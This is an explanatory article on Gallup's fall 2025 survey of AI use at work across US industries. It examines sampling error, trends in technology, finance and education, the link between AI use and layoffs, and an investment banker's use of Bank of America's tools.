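# Industry gaps in AI use at work in Gallup's fall 2025 Workforce survey

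## What Gallup asked and what it found in each industry

Gallup, the American polling company, surveys employed adults in the United States every quarter. Since 2023, Gallup has asked in this Workforce survey how often people use artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs. In fall 2025, 22,368 people answered the question between 30 October and 13 November, and Gallup published the results in January 2026. Its release, *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* (Kemp), reported that 77% of employees in technology and 33% in retail said they used AI at work at least a few times a year. Many Americans learned of the figures from the Associated Press (AP) article *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), which combined them with interviews with four workers.

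Each quarterly round of the survey is a wave. The fall 2025 wave also goes by the name Q4 2025.

### Who answered

The respondents belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 people who take surveys from time to time. Gallup recruits them by dialing random telephone numbers or drawing addresses at random, and nobody can volunteer. Pollsters call such a panel probability-based, and the random selection justifies a margin of error.

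Gallup asks the AI question only on the web, of panel members aged 18 and over who work full or part time for an organization, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the page where the company keeps its running results. About 80,000 of the 100,000 members can take a web survey. The others have no working email contact and are probably not heavy users of chatbots, so leaving them out may raise the figures for AI use somewhat, though it is hard to say by how much among people with jobs. In a set of answers about the panel, Gallup (2022) noted that the handling of people without internet access matters especially when a survey's topic may be related to internet use, and AI at work is surely such a topic.

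As of 2022, about 10% of the people Gallup tried to recruit typically joined its panel, and about 40% of the members invited to a one-week survey completed it, so roughly 4% of the people originally approached end up in a given survey. To correct for this, Gallup gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups until the sample matches the population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. The population figures come from the Current Population Survey, the federal government's monthly household survey. Gallup does not weight by industry. If the retail workers who join panels are more at ease with computers than other retail workers of the same age and schooling, the weighting does not correct for that difference.

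### The question and its three thresholds

Gallup asked people how often they use artificial intelligence in their role. They could choose one of seven answers. The first was daily, followed by a few times a week, a month or a year, then once a year, less often than that, and never. This list comes from The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), a South African outlet's report on the next wave of the survey, and it fits the categories Gallup used in the fall.

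From these answers Gallup builds three overlapping groups:

- Daily users chose the first option.
- Frequent users chose either of the first two, so they use AI at least a few times a week, and the group contains all the daily users.
- Total users chose any of the first four, which puts the bar at a few times a year. A clerk who consults a chatbot every hour and one who tried it three or four times since last winter both count.

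The survey has no answer option for using AI exactly once a week, so people who do must round up or down. "Frequent" use is therefore not quite the same as "weekly" use, although both The Common Sense and Gallup's commentary call it "weekly".

In Q4 2025, 12% of all employees were daily users and 26% were frequent users, while 49% said they never used AI in their role. Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* puts total users at 46%. The remaining 5% answered "once a year" or "less than once a year", and Gallup counts them as neither total users nor "never". (Since Gallup rounds to whole numbers, the true share could be between 4% and 6%.) Subtracting the shares also shows that much of the use was infrequent. About 14% of employees used AI a few times a week but not daily, and another 20% used it only a few times a month or a few times a year.

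All of these figures are self-reported, and people are not especially good at recalling how often they did something over a year. The question also leaves each respondent to decide what counts as artificial intelligence. An accountant whose ledger program uses machine learning to flag odd entries might answer "never", while a colleague counts the same feature as AI. Most people probably think of chatbots. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, drawing on Gallup's surveys from earlier in 2025, reported that more than six in ten of those who used AI at work used chatbots or virtual assistants, while 36% used writing and editing tools and 14% used coding assistants. If respondents do have chatbots in mind, the survey misses some of the AI that runs inside other products, and it may miss more of it in a warehouse or a factory than in an office.

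### The ten industries

The table shows the share of employees in each industry who said they used AI in their role in Q4 2025. A dash means the figure does not appear in the text of Gallup's articles on the wave or in the text of press accounts of it.

| Industry | Total users (a few times a year or more) | Frequent users (a few times a week or more) | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 57% | 31% |
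| Finance | 64% | 40% | — |
| Colleges and universities | 63% | — | — |
| Professional services | 62% | 36% | 16% |
| K-12 education | 56% | — | — |
| Community or social services | 41% to 43% | — | — |
| Government or public policy | 41% to 43% | — | — |
| Health care | 41% | 25% | 13% |
| Manufacturing | about 41% | — | — |
| Retail | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| All employees | 46% | 26% | 12% |

For community or social services, government, health care and manufacturing, Kemp's text gives only a joint range of about 41% to 43%. The exact health care figures come from Becker's Hospital Review. Manufacturing was at 38% in the August wave and rose three points, which makes 41%, give or take a point for rounding. The figure for frequent users in finance comes from another Gallup article, Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*.

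Makridis also reports that 43% of public-sector employees were total users and 21% were frequent users. These figures don't belong in the government row, because the public sector includes public school teachers and Gallup's industry list has a separate line for K-12 education. The sector figures are also odd, because Makridis puts total users at 41% of private-sector employees, which leaves both sectors below the national 46%. Either a third group, perhaps employees of nonprofits, has a much higher rate than both, or Makridis worked from a different base.

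Averaging the ten rows also won't give the national figure, because the list has no row for construction, transport, hotels or restaurants, and people in those trades presumably still count among all employees.

The gap between technology and retail is smaller in percentage points, but larger as a ratio, when counting frequent or daily users instead of all users. Technology leads retail by 44 percentage points in total users, 38 in frequent users and 21 in daily users. Its share of total users is 2.3 times retail's, and its shares of frequent and daily users are each about three times retail's.

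Among industries with both figures in the table, frequent users made up 74% of total users in technology, about 63% in finance, 61% in health care, and 58% in both professional services and retail. Outside technology, then, the industries differ mainly in how many people use AI at all. Retail users used AI about as regularly as users in professional services. A slightly larger share of them used it daily (10 of 33, against 16 of 62), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

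### Rounded figures and the wrong wave

O'Brien and Sanders wrote that about 6 in 10 technology workers use AI frequently and about 3 in 10 use it daily. These are the table's 57% and 31%, rounded. The rounding is fair, but a reader who converts "6 in 10" back to 60% adds three percentage points. The same story also uses "about 6 in 10" for the share of AI users who rely on chatbots, from an earlier survey, and for the share of employees who in 2023 thought it not at all likely that they would lose their job to new technology.

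Mixing up waves is a more serious error. Gallup had asked the same question from 5 to 19 August 2025, with a sample of 23,068, which is easily mistaken for the fall sample of 22,368. In the August wave, 45% of employees were total users, 23% frequent users and 10% daily users. TechForge's *Gallup Workforce AI shows details of ML adoption in US workplaces* (2026) appeared three days after the date Becker's Hospital Review gives for Gallup's release on the fall wave. It presented Gallup's findings as covering the period to the end of December 2025, but its next paragraph mentions an August survey of more than 23,000 adults, and its numbers come from that survey: 45% overall, about 10% daily, and a little under 60% in finance and professional services. Gallup already had newer figures for those two industries, 64% and 62%. The sample size is the quickest way to check which wave a source used,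 though "more than 23,000" also fits the February 2026 wave, which had 23,717 respondents (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*).

### How far off an industry figure could be

The fall wave's published margin of sampling error is plus or minus one percentage point for the full sample of 22,368 respondents. Each industry makes up only a small share of that sample, so its margin is several times as wide.

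For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. Weighting makes the true margin wider, because counting some answers more than others leaves the sample with less information than its size suggests. For the February 2026 wave, with 23,717 respondents and p at 50%, the formula gives a margin of 0.64 points, while The Common Sense reports 0.9. The reported margin is about 1.4 times as large, and statisticians call the square of that ratio, about 2 here, the design effect. A design effect of 2 means that the weighted sample is only as informative as a simple random sample half its size.

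Kemp's release does not give the number of respondents who worked in technology. This example uses 1,500, about 7% of the sample, but the true number could be quite different. With a design effect of 2, the effective sample size would be 750. The margin of error would then be about 3.0 points for the 77% who were total users, 3.5 for the 57% who were frequent users and 3.3 for the 31% who were daily users.

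Errors of this size don't change the main result, because the 44-point lead over retail is about ten times the margin of error on the difference. But they make the finer rankings unreliable. Finance at 64%, colleges at 63% and professional services at 62% are effectively tied, as are the four industries between 41% and 43%.

Quarterly changes are less certain because both waves contribute error. The next table compares the changes since August 2025 with the margin of error each would have if every industry had 1,500 respondents in both waves and the two samples were independent. Kemp's release does not mention the health care change, which is calculated here from the two waves' figures.

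| Measure | August 2025 | October–November 2025 | Change in points | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, frequent users | 50% | 57% | +7 | ±5.0 |
| Finance, total users | 58% | 64% | +6 | ±4.9 |
| Professional services, total users | 57% | 62% | +5 | ±5.0 |
| Health care, total users | 37% | 41% | +4 | ±4.9 |
| Manufacturing, total users | 38% | about 41% | +3 | ±4.9 |
| Technology, total users | 76% | 77% | +1 | ±4.3 |
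| Retail, total users | 33% | 33% | 0 | ±4.8 |

On these assumptions, the rise in frequent use among technology workers is larger than its margin of error, and would be unless the industry had fewer than about 800 respondents. The rise in finance also exceeds its margin, but it would not with 1,000 respondents instead of 1,500. The rise in professional services is about equal to its margin. The three-point rise in manufacturing is well within its margin, and Gallup would need about 4,100 manufacturing workers in each wave, nearly a fifth of its whole sample, for a rise of that size to be significant. In retail, "no change" is compatible with a real rise or fall of more than four points, so the figures give little support to the idea that use stayed flat there while it rose in the other industries. The national figures are much more precise. The rise in frequent users among all employees,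 from 23% to 26%, is well outside its margin of about 1.1 points. The change in total users, from 45% to 46%, is within its margin of 1.3 points, and Kemp rightly calls it flat.

Gallup draws every wave from the same panel, so some people probably answered in both August and the fall. Their answers would tend to move together, which makes the real margins on the changes narrower than those in the table. However, ten industries at three thresholds give thirty possible changes per quarter, and one or two of them should exceed a 95% margin by chance even if AI use had not changed in any industry. Kemp picked out finance and professional services because they had risen most, and the largest of many noisy changes are the most likely to be partly due to luck. This is less of a concern for the seven-point rise in technology, since on the same assumptions a jump that large would occur by chance only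 about once in 150 comparisons.

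## Technology workers

Technology had the highest AI use of any industry in Gallup's fall 2025 survey. By then the industry was gaining few new users, but existing users were using AI more often. The table lists Gallup's published figures for technology employees.

| Wave | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | — | 50% | — |
| August 2025 | 76% | 50% | — |
| October–November 2025 | 77% | 57% | 31% |
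| August 2026 | — | — | 44% |

Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* puts frequent use among technology workers at 50% in Q2 2025, and Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* reports the same figure for August. Frequent use therefore seems to have stayed flat over the summer and then risen seven points by the fall, though the real rise may have been smoother. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* puts technology workers at 6% of employed adults, which would be about 1,340 of the fall respondents. With a sample that size, the margin of error on a seven-point rise is about 5.3 points.

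### More frequent use without more users

In August 2025, 50% of technology employees were frequent users of AI, 26% used it a few times a month or a few times a year, and 24% used it less than that or never. By the fall, those shares were 57%, 20% and 23%. The share of occasional users fell six points while the share of frequent users rose seven, so most of the increase probably came from occasional users who began to use AI every week. Kemp interprets the figures the same way.

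Two snapshots can't prove it, since people also change jobs between waves. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed individual members of the Gallup Panel from one wave to the next, in a sample of 33,743 workers aged 20 to 65. Of the occasional users, 28% had become frequent users by the next wave and 17.5% had stopped. About 25% of non-users had started, and 7% of frequent users had stopped. (The waves were a year apart until 2025 and a quarter apart after that, so these rates mix long and short intervals.)

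These averages cover all industries, but they help explain why total use can level off well before everyone uses AI. In an industry with technology's August 2025 mix of users, about 6 of every 100 employees would start using AI before the next wave at Makridis's rates, and about 8 would stop, which would lower total use slightly. Total use in technology held steady, so its workers presumably stop using AI less often than the average worker, or its non-users start more often.

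People who still don't use AI may also be harder to persuade than those who started early. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that, in the February 2026 wave, 46% of non-users in organizations that make AI tools available preferred to keep working as they do now, 43% were ethically opposed to using AI, and 39% did not believe it could help with their work. These figures cover all industries, but technology companies also employ receptionists and building staff, some of whom may see little use for a chatbot.

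Meanwhile, a programmer who goes from one question a month to using AI all day adds nothing to total use.

### Whether adoption reached a plateau

O'Brien and Sanders wrote that daily or regular use in technology had grown significantly since 2023, but that adoption "could be starting to plateau" after an explosive increase between 2024 and 2025. Kemp's release made the narrower claim that growth in total users showed signs of leveling. The AP story left out "total", so a reader could easily take the remark to include frequent use. Read that way, the remark was wrong when it was published, because frequent use had just jumped.

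The August 2026 wave makes the broader reading even harder to defend. Gallup found that 44% of technology employees used AI daily, 13 points more than the previous fall. With about 1,350 technology workers in each wave, the margin of error on that change would be around 5 points. New users can't account for the whole increase. Even if every technology employee had become a user by August 2026, 44% of users would have been daily users, up from 40% (31 of every 77) in the fall.

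The plateau in total use lasted at least one quarter, but what happened next is less clear. Makridis found that in Q1 2026 about 60% of workers in an industry group called "Technology/Math" were frequent users and 22% were occasional users, or roughly 82% in total. That isn't directly comparable with the 77% in Gallup's published series, because his age limits and possibly his industry grouping differ. But he also compared the average of the two middle quarters of 2025 with the average of the next two quarters. Frequent use rose by 9 or 10 points and occasional use fell by about 5, which implies that total use rose by 4 or 5. That increase is close to the likely margin of error, but it gives some reason to think that more workers were still starting to use AI.

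Measuring daily use will eventually run into the same problem, because it counts a manager who asks a chatbot one question each morning the same as a programmer who hands most of the day's work to AI. Workers could still be relying on AI for more of their work after the share of daily users stops rising.

### Coding and automation

Coding assistants and automation are especially important uses of AI in technology jobs. Coding assistants suggest the next lines of a program, write longer pieces of code from plain-English descriptions, and help find errors. Workers also set up AI to automate recurring processes, such as sorting incoming support requests.

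Gallup's articles report these uses for AI users in all industries combined. Kemp found that 14% of AI users used coding assistants in Q2 2025. The share was 22% among frequent users and 8% among less frequent users. A year later, Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reported that 16% of AI users used AI for coding assistance and 16% for automation. Coding assistance was again at 22% among frequent users and 8% among infrequent users, while automation was at 21% and 8%. The two surveys differ slightly because the first asked about types of tools and the second about types of use.

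If the answers are comparable, neither frequent nor infrequent users became more likely to code with AI over that year. The share of all users who did so rose from 14% to 16% because frequent users grew from about 48% of users to about 58%. Because the number of users also grew, the share of all employees who coded with AI rose from roughly 5.6% to 8.3%.

That last figure is larger than the technology industry's share of workers, which is about 6%. Even if every technology employee coded with AI, roughly a quarter of the people who code with AI would have to work in other industries, perhaps as programmers in banks or analysts in hospitals. The coding figures are therefore a loose guide to how technology workers use AI.

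People who use AI for coding or automation report the largest benefits. In each of these two groups, 77% said AI had a somewhat or extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 68% of those who use it for writing and editing and 65% of those who use it for search or research. The survey was conducted in May 2026, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, which notes that the benefits seem to arise more in individual tasks than in whole workplace systems.

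These are workers' own judgments, and Kemp warns against reading a related pattern as cause and effect. Among people who used AI for one or two purposes, 45% reported a productivity gain, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Kemp says that employees who already find AI valuable may look for more ways to use it, and that some jobs offer more opportunities than others. Coding calls for the same caution, because about four in five of the people who code with AI are frequent users, so their 77% may partly reflect how much they use AI in general. The figure may also leave out people who found a coding assistant unhelpful, since they have probably stopped using it.

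### AI use and layoffs

In June 2026 several news outlets reported that technology workers who rarely use AI face three times the layoff risk of their colleagues. The finding comes from James and Pendell's release, which is mostly about hiring and downsizing. Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) adds the sample sizes. In February 2026 Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 people, of whom 660 were unemployed because of a layoff. The laid-off workers reported how often they had used AI in their previous job. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* supplies the middle row of the comparison:

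| AI use at work | Employed workers | Laid-off workers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users (once a year or less) | 50% | 62% |
| Infrequent users (a few times a month or a few times a year) | 22% | 16% |
| Frequent users | 28% | 22% |

Gallup used a statistical model to estimate the probability of a layoff, which was about 6% for technology workers who used AI at least monthly and 18% for those who used it less often. The gap was much smaller in the rest of the workforce, 3% compared with 5%, according to NDTV. James and Pendell say the overall pattern holds after accounting for age, education, industry and the time since the layoff.

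The difference in layoff risk among technology workers is estimated from a small number of people. James and Pendell report that 13% of the laid-off workers came from the industry, which would be about 86 of the 660. If a third of technology workers use AI less than monthly, those 86 would include about 52 who rarely used it and 34 who used it regularly. With a typical allowance for weighting, the true ratio of rare users' risk to regular users' risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.5. The higher risk for rare users is probably not due to chance in sampling, but "three times" is a rough estimate.

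Timing could account for part of the gap in the whole workforce. Most of the laid-off workers (80%) had lost their jobs within the past year, and they described their AI use in those jobs. Gallup compared them with people employed in February 2026, after a year in which AI use had risen quickly. In Q2 2025, 60% of all employees were non-users by this definition and 19% were frequent users, close to the laid-off group's 62% and 22%. Gallup's adjustment for the time since the layoff should help, but James and Pendell don't explain how it works for employed people, who have no layoff to count from. Timing matters less in technology, where total use was already 76% in August 2025.

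The survey also counts anyone who had found a new job by February as employed. If AI users find jobs faster, few of them would be among the unemployed, even if employers had not considered AI when choosing whom to dismiss.

James and Pendell mention differences in skills, type of role and other unmeasured factors. Role seems especially important because they list industry, but not occupation, among their adjustments. For instance, a software company that cuts its recruiters and office managers may be dismissing people who had less use for AI than its programmers did, in which case their higher layoff risk would come from their jobs rather than from how much they used AI.

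AI use could also directly protect workers from layoffs. In The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, suggested that frequent users may get more done, or that employers may track how often people use AI and take that into account. Harter disapproves of such tracking because it encourages people to overuse the tools.

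Across the whole workforce, frequent AI users don't appear to be safer from layoffs than infrequent users. They should be if higher productivity were the main reason AI users make up a smaller share of laid-off workers than of employed workers. Infrequent users' share of laid-off workers was 0.73 times their share of employed workers, and the ratio for frequent users was 0.79. These ratios are too close to distinguish the two groups, so the visible divide is between people who use AI at all and people who don't. James and Pendell found the same pattern in technology when they compared frequent users with everyone else, but that comparison puts infrequent users and non-users in one group.

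Technology workers and fully remote workers were both overrepresented among the laid-off, and both groups tend to use AI more than average. On that basis alone, the laid-off should have included a smaller share of non-users than the employed workforce. They included a larger share, which counts in favor of a real link between not using AI and being laid off.

Only 1% of the laid-off workers, or about seven people, named AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff. Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026) lists the most common answers as restructuring (15%), cost-cutting (11%) and economic conditions (11%). James and Pendell note that AI may have influenced some of those decisions without the workers knowing. The Spokesman-Review, however, reported that companies cited AI for about 40% of the job cuts they announced in May 2026,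 according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Most of the layoffs in Gallup's sample happened earlier, so the two figures don't directly conflict. Neither figure supports the Human Resources Director headline's claim that workers lost their jobs because they didn't use AI.

In Q2 2025, 21% of technology workers thought it at least somewhat likely that automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years, compared with 15% of all employees. Makridis found in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that frequent AI users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their jobs in that time.

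Layoffs can also raise the industry's AI figures without anyone changing their habits, because laid-off workers who rarely used AI are no longer counted as employees, but the effect is probably small. If a third of technology workers used AI less than monthly, and layoffs matched Gallup's rates of 18% for that group and 6% for everyone else, the daily share would rise from 31% to about 32%. Nearly all of the rise to 44% must have come from something else.

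## Finance and professional services, and the investment banker

Total AI use was still growing in finance and professional services in fall 2025, when it had leveled off in technology. Since August, it had risen six points to 64% of employees in finance and five points to 62% in professional services. eWeek's *Which Jobs Are Using AI the Most?* reports that about one-third of employees in both industries were frequent users in August. By the fall, that share had risen to 40% in finance and 36% in professional services.

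Occasional users stayed at roughly a quarter of employees in both finance and professional services. In technology, that group had shrunk as its members became frequent users. In finance and professional services, new users apparently replaced those who began using AI frequently, although the "about one-third" figure is too rough to be sure.

In fall 2025, 16% of professional services employees used AI daily. By August 2026, 24% did, compared with 29% in finance. Kemp gives no daily figure for finance in the fall, but it can't have been above 40%, the share who were frequent users.

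### A banker who uses AI every day

O'Brien and Sanders illustrated the finance figures with the example of Andrea Tanzi, a 28-year-old investment banker at Bank of America in New York. Tanzi uses AI tools daily to condense documents and data sets that he said would otherwise take several hours to go through. He also uses Erica, the bank's internal chatbot, for administrative tasks.

Investment bankers advise companies on mergers and on raising money, which requires reading many contracts, company filings and financial statements. Tanzi's work is not typical of the finance industry, which also employs bank tellers and insurance clerks, and daily AI users like him were a minority even in finance. His "several hours" is the time a review would take without AI. O'Brien and Sanders don't report how long it takes with AI, so the time saved is unknown.

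### Erica and the bank's other tools

Bank of America has two assistants called Erica. Customers have used one in the bank's mobile app since 2018, and employees have had a separate version, Erica for Employees, since 2020. Tanzi presumably meant the employee version. According to Bank of America's *AI Adoption by BofA's Global Workforce Improves Productivity, Client Service* (2025), it began as technical support for tasks such as resetting passwords and activating devices, and in 2023 the bank extended it to questions about health benefits, payroll and tax forms. Over 90% of the bank's 213,000 employees use it, and calls to the IT service desk have fallen by more than half. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* gives the share of employees as 95%.

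A general chatbot such as ChatGPT uses generative AI to compose a new answer each time, so it can attempt almost any request but can also make things up. The customer version of Erica matches each question to a prepared answer. Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) lists the number of prepared answers as more than 700. American Banker reported that, as of April 2025, the bank was not using generative AI in the customer version. This type of assistant can't summarize a merger agreement, for example, but it also won't make up a payroll rule.

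The employee version grew out of the same technology, but it may have become more like ChatGPT by the time Tanzi spoke to the AP. The bank planned to add generative AI to it during 2025. Lazzaro (2026), in *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy*, describes Erica as a platform that lets engineers swap language models, and reports that the bank rebuilt it in 2025 for newer models. Still, "administrative tasks" sounds like a reference to the older functions.

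Bank of America's 90% figure is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that 64% of finance employees used AI at least a few times a year. The bank may be well ahead of smaller firms, and its count includes staff worldwide, with no minimum frequency of use. Someone who reset a password through Erica last spring might also not count that as using AI when answering Gallup.

The bank has other tools for work closer to Tanzi's document reviews, and its 2025 release on the global workforce describes several of them. *BofA's New GenAI Assistant Transforms Global Payments Solutions* (Bank of America, 2025) covers AskGPS, an assistant for the team that sells payment services to businesses. Bank of America (2026) announced a set of meeting tools for wealth advisers.

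| Staff | What the AI does | The bank's claim about time |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and trading | Searches and summarizes the bank's market research | — |
| Business and commercial bankers | Drafts materials for client meetings | Preparation can take several hours per meeting; tens of thousands of hours a year could go to other work |
| Payments salespeople and bankers | Answers client questions from over 3,200 internal documents (AskGPS) | Inquiries that could take an hour now take seconds |
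| Wealth advisers | Prepares for meetings, takes notes and lists next steps | — |
| Software developers | Helps write and improve code | Efficiency gains of over 20% |

None of these is specifically for investment bankers. Lazzaro also lists a tool called Capital Markets Insights, which sounds closer to Tanzi's job, but gives no details. Outside suppliers have since entered the field. In September 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, which connects its GPT-6 Astra model to company data from firms such as PitchBook. Lucy (2026) suggested in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* that the product may threaten the role of junior analysts.

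### Why documents suit AI, and what the banker still has to do

Condensing information is one of the most common uses of AI at work. In Gallup's Q2 2025 wave, 42% of those who used AI at least yearly used it to consolidate information, according to Kemp. In a document review, the banker supplies the material, so the model doesn't have to rely only on its training. The banker can also compare any claim in the summary with the original page, and checking a number that way takes much less time than finding it in a 200-page filing. Poleg's *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry* found that reported time savings are largest in industries where more of the work consists of handling information.

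Some errors in an AI summary are easier to catch than others. A banker can look up a revenue figure to check it, but the only sure way to find out that the summary omits a clause letting the buyer walk away is to read the contract. How much time AI saves therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be. A banker who wants a first impression of a company can just skim the summary, but one who is about to send figures to a client has to check the source. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, demands accuracy from the bank's own systems: "The data has to be perfect," as Crosman (2026) quotes him in the title of an article on Erica. The bank also says its approach includes human oversight and accountability for all outcomes, so a banker can't blame the software for a wrong number.

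Confidentiality limits which AI tools a banker can use. Investment bankers often know about a merger before the public does. US securities law prohibits trading on this information and requires brokerage firms to have procedures against its misuse. A banker who pastes a draft merger agreement into a personal chatbot account has sent it to an outside company. The bank's internal tools need limits too, because an assistant that could search every team's files might show a trader what the merger team is working on.

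These rules give banks a reason to provide their own tools. AskGPS, for instance, runs on documents the bank has vetted, and the notetaker for wealth advisers works only with the client's consent. The consultant Aaron McPherson told American Banker that employees will use generative AI anyway, and that giving it to them first helps keep the IT department informed. A shared platform also lets the bank set up security once for many tools. But the bank's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, acknowledged to Lazzaro that sending every idea through one platform risks slowing the organization down.

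### Survey evidence on time saved

Gallup's latest evidence partly supports Tanzi's account. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Kemp found that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. Searching is a large part of document review. Mental effort may be unchanged because people still have to judge the information they find, though the finding doesn't show that this is the reason.

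In May 2026, workers used generative AI in 6.3% of work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of work hours, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026). In a 40-hour week, that is about two and a half hours of use and 52 minutes saved. The estimates come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey of workers aged 18 to 64.

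In their survey, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* counts everyone else's savings as zero. A companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, combines how many days people used AI with how long they actively used it on those days.

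| Group, Q2 2026 | Work hours assisted by AI | Work hours saved | Implied cut in time on assisted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employed adults | 6.3% | 2.2% | 26% |
| Finance and insurance | 9.7% | 3.3% | 25% |
| Business and financial operations occupations | 8.4% | 2.9% | 26% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Across all workers, 6.3 hours of work with AI would have taken about 8.5 hours without it, so AI cut the time by roughly a quarter, and the cut is almost the same in finance. Finance workers save more of their week because they use AI for more of it. The survey results don't show that each hour of use saves them more than it saves other workers.

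The finance figures come from a small part of the sample and vary a good deal. Bick and colleagues put assisted hours in finance at 9.6% in Q4 2024 and 4.8% one quarter later, a drop that is probably noise. Over the three quarters to Q2 2026, assisted hours averaged 9.7%, close to the Q4 2024 figure, and hours saved averaged 3.3%.

A more serious problem is that all the savings depend on people's own estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* calls the measurements "inherently approximate". The highest answer available is "more than 4" hours, so a banker who saves twelve hours a week gives the same answer as one who saves five. If the economists assign too few hours to that answer, their average is too low.

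A larger survey suggests that it might be. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) asked 20,275 workers about AI in the summer of 2026. Of these, 9% said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and another 24% said it saved them between one and eight. Even at the bottom of those ranges, 100 workers would save 96 hours a week, or 2.4% of their time if they all worked 40 hours. That minimum is slightly above the RPS estimate. But unlike Gallup's sample, this one was not random, so it may contain too many keen AI users.

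Lazer and colleagues also found that 54% of workers in banking and finance and 50% in professional services saved at least an hour a week, compared with 74% in information and technology and 26% in health care and social assistance.

### How large savings shrink to a small average

A banker can save hours on one document even if the average worker saves less than an hour a week. The average is low partly because most workers don't use generative AI in a given week. The FRED Blog reports that 39.2% did in Q2 2026. Averaged over those users alone, the RPS savings are about 5.5% of their hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

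The savings are very uneven among users as well. Lazer and colleagues found that half of all the hours saved went to 8% of workers. If the RPS total were divided the same way among 100 full-time workers, eight would each save more than five hours a week, and the other 92 would average about 28 minutes. Tanzi could easily be one of the eight.

Also, a task on which AI saves a lot of time may not come up often. About 55% of workers use AI on the job, and roughly a third of those said it cuts the time they need for a given assignment by one to two hours, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*, which drew on Census Bureau data. An hour and a half saved on a monthly report is less than 1% of a full-time worker's month. Bank of America expects AskGPS to save tens of thousands of hours a year, which is also a small saving when spread over its whole staff. Even 100,000 hours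 would be 28 minutes a year for each of its 213,000 employees, although the payments team would notice a much larger difference.

Using AI also does not always save time. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults by the research group Epoch AI, workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks in which AI helped with part of the work. They reported saving time more often when AI did most or all of a task, but AI rarely did that much.

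When AI saves time, people often spend it on more work (Fortune, 2026). Some of that work comes from employers. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI also said their employer had expected more of them since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people use it. A banker who reviews three companies in the time one used to take may not go home any earlier, though the bank gets more analysis for the same salary.

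Hours saved don't show whether that extra work earns the bank any money. For years, banks told investors about AI usage and hours saved, but few said how much money AI made them, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026). Bank of America, Société Générale and Commerzbank have since included savings from AI in their plans, so investors will be able to compare the promised savings with the results.

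## Schools and colleges, and the art teacher

In fall 2025, 63% of college and university employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, about the same share as in finance and professional services. In K-12 education (kindergarten through high school), the share was 56%. Both figures cover all employees, including teachers, professors, school secretaries, aides, bus drivers, university accountants and students who also work at their school or college.

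### Many users, but few daily users

Education stands out much less on regular use. In August 2025, 25% of K-12 employees were frequent users, up from 10% in Q2 2023. The table shows the three thresholds, each from a different wave because Gallup's articles don't give all three for education in any one wave.

| Industry | Total users, fall 2025 | Frequent users, August 2025 | Daily users, August 2026 |
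|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 50% | 44% |
| Finance | 64% | 33% | 29% |
| Colleges and universities | 63% | — | 8% to 17% |
| Professional services | 62% | 30% | 24% |
| K-12 education | 56% | 25% | 8% to 17% |
| Health care | 41% | 21% | 8% to 17% |
| Retail | 33% | 18% | 8% to 17% |
| All employees | 46% | 23% | 16% |

K-12 education was ten percentage points above the national figure for total use but only two points above it for frequent use, a gap within the likely margin of error for one industry. Its lead over health care was 15 points for total use but only 4 for frequent use. By the fall, 25% of health care workers were frequent users too, so schools kept that 4-point lead only if their frequent use had grown.

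The contrast is sharper for colleges, which were one point behind finance in total use in fall 2025 but at least 12 points behind in daily use the following August. Gallup gives only a range for daily use in the seven industries below the top three. That range puts colleges at most one point above the national figure, and K-12 education could have ranked anywhere from fourth to last.

The ranking of sectors can even reverse within a single wave, depending on the measure of use. In Q4 2025, the public sector, which includes public schools, was slightly ahead of the private sector in total use, but Makridis found it four points behind in frequent use.

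The school calendar probably explains part of this pattern. Teachers write report cards and recommendation letters a few times a year, and they have little time to consult a chatbot with 30 students in the room. A teacher who used AI only for report cards would count toward total use but not frequent use. Many schools were also still on summer break during the August 2025 wave, so some teachers had to describe their habits from the spring.

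### An art teacher's letters

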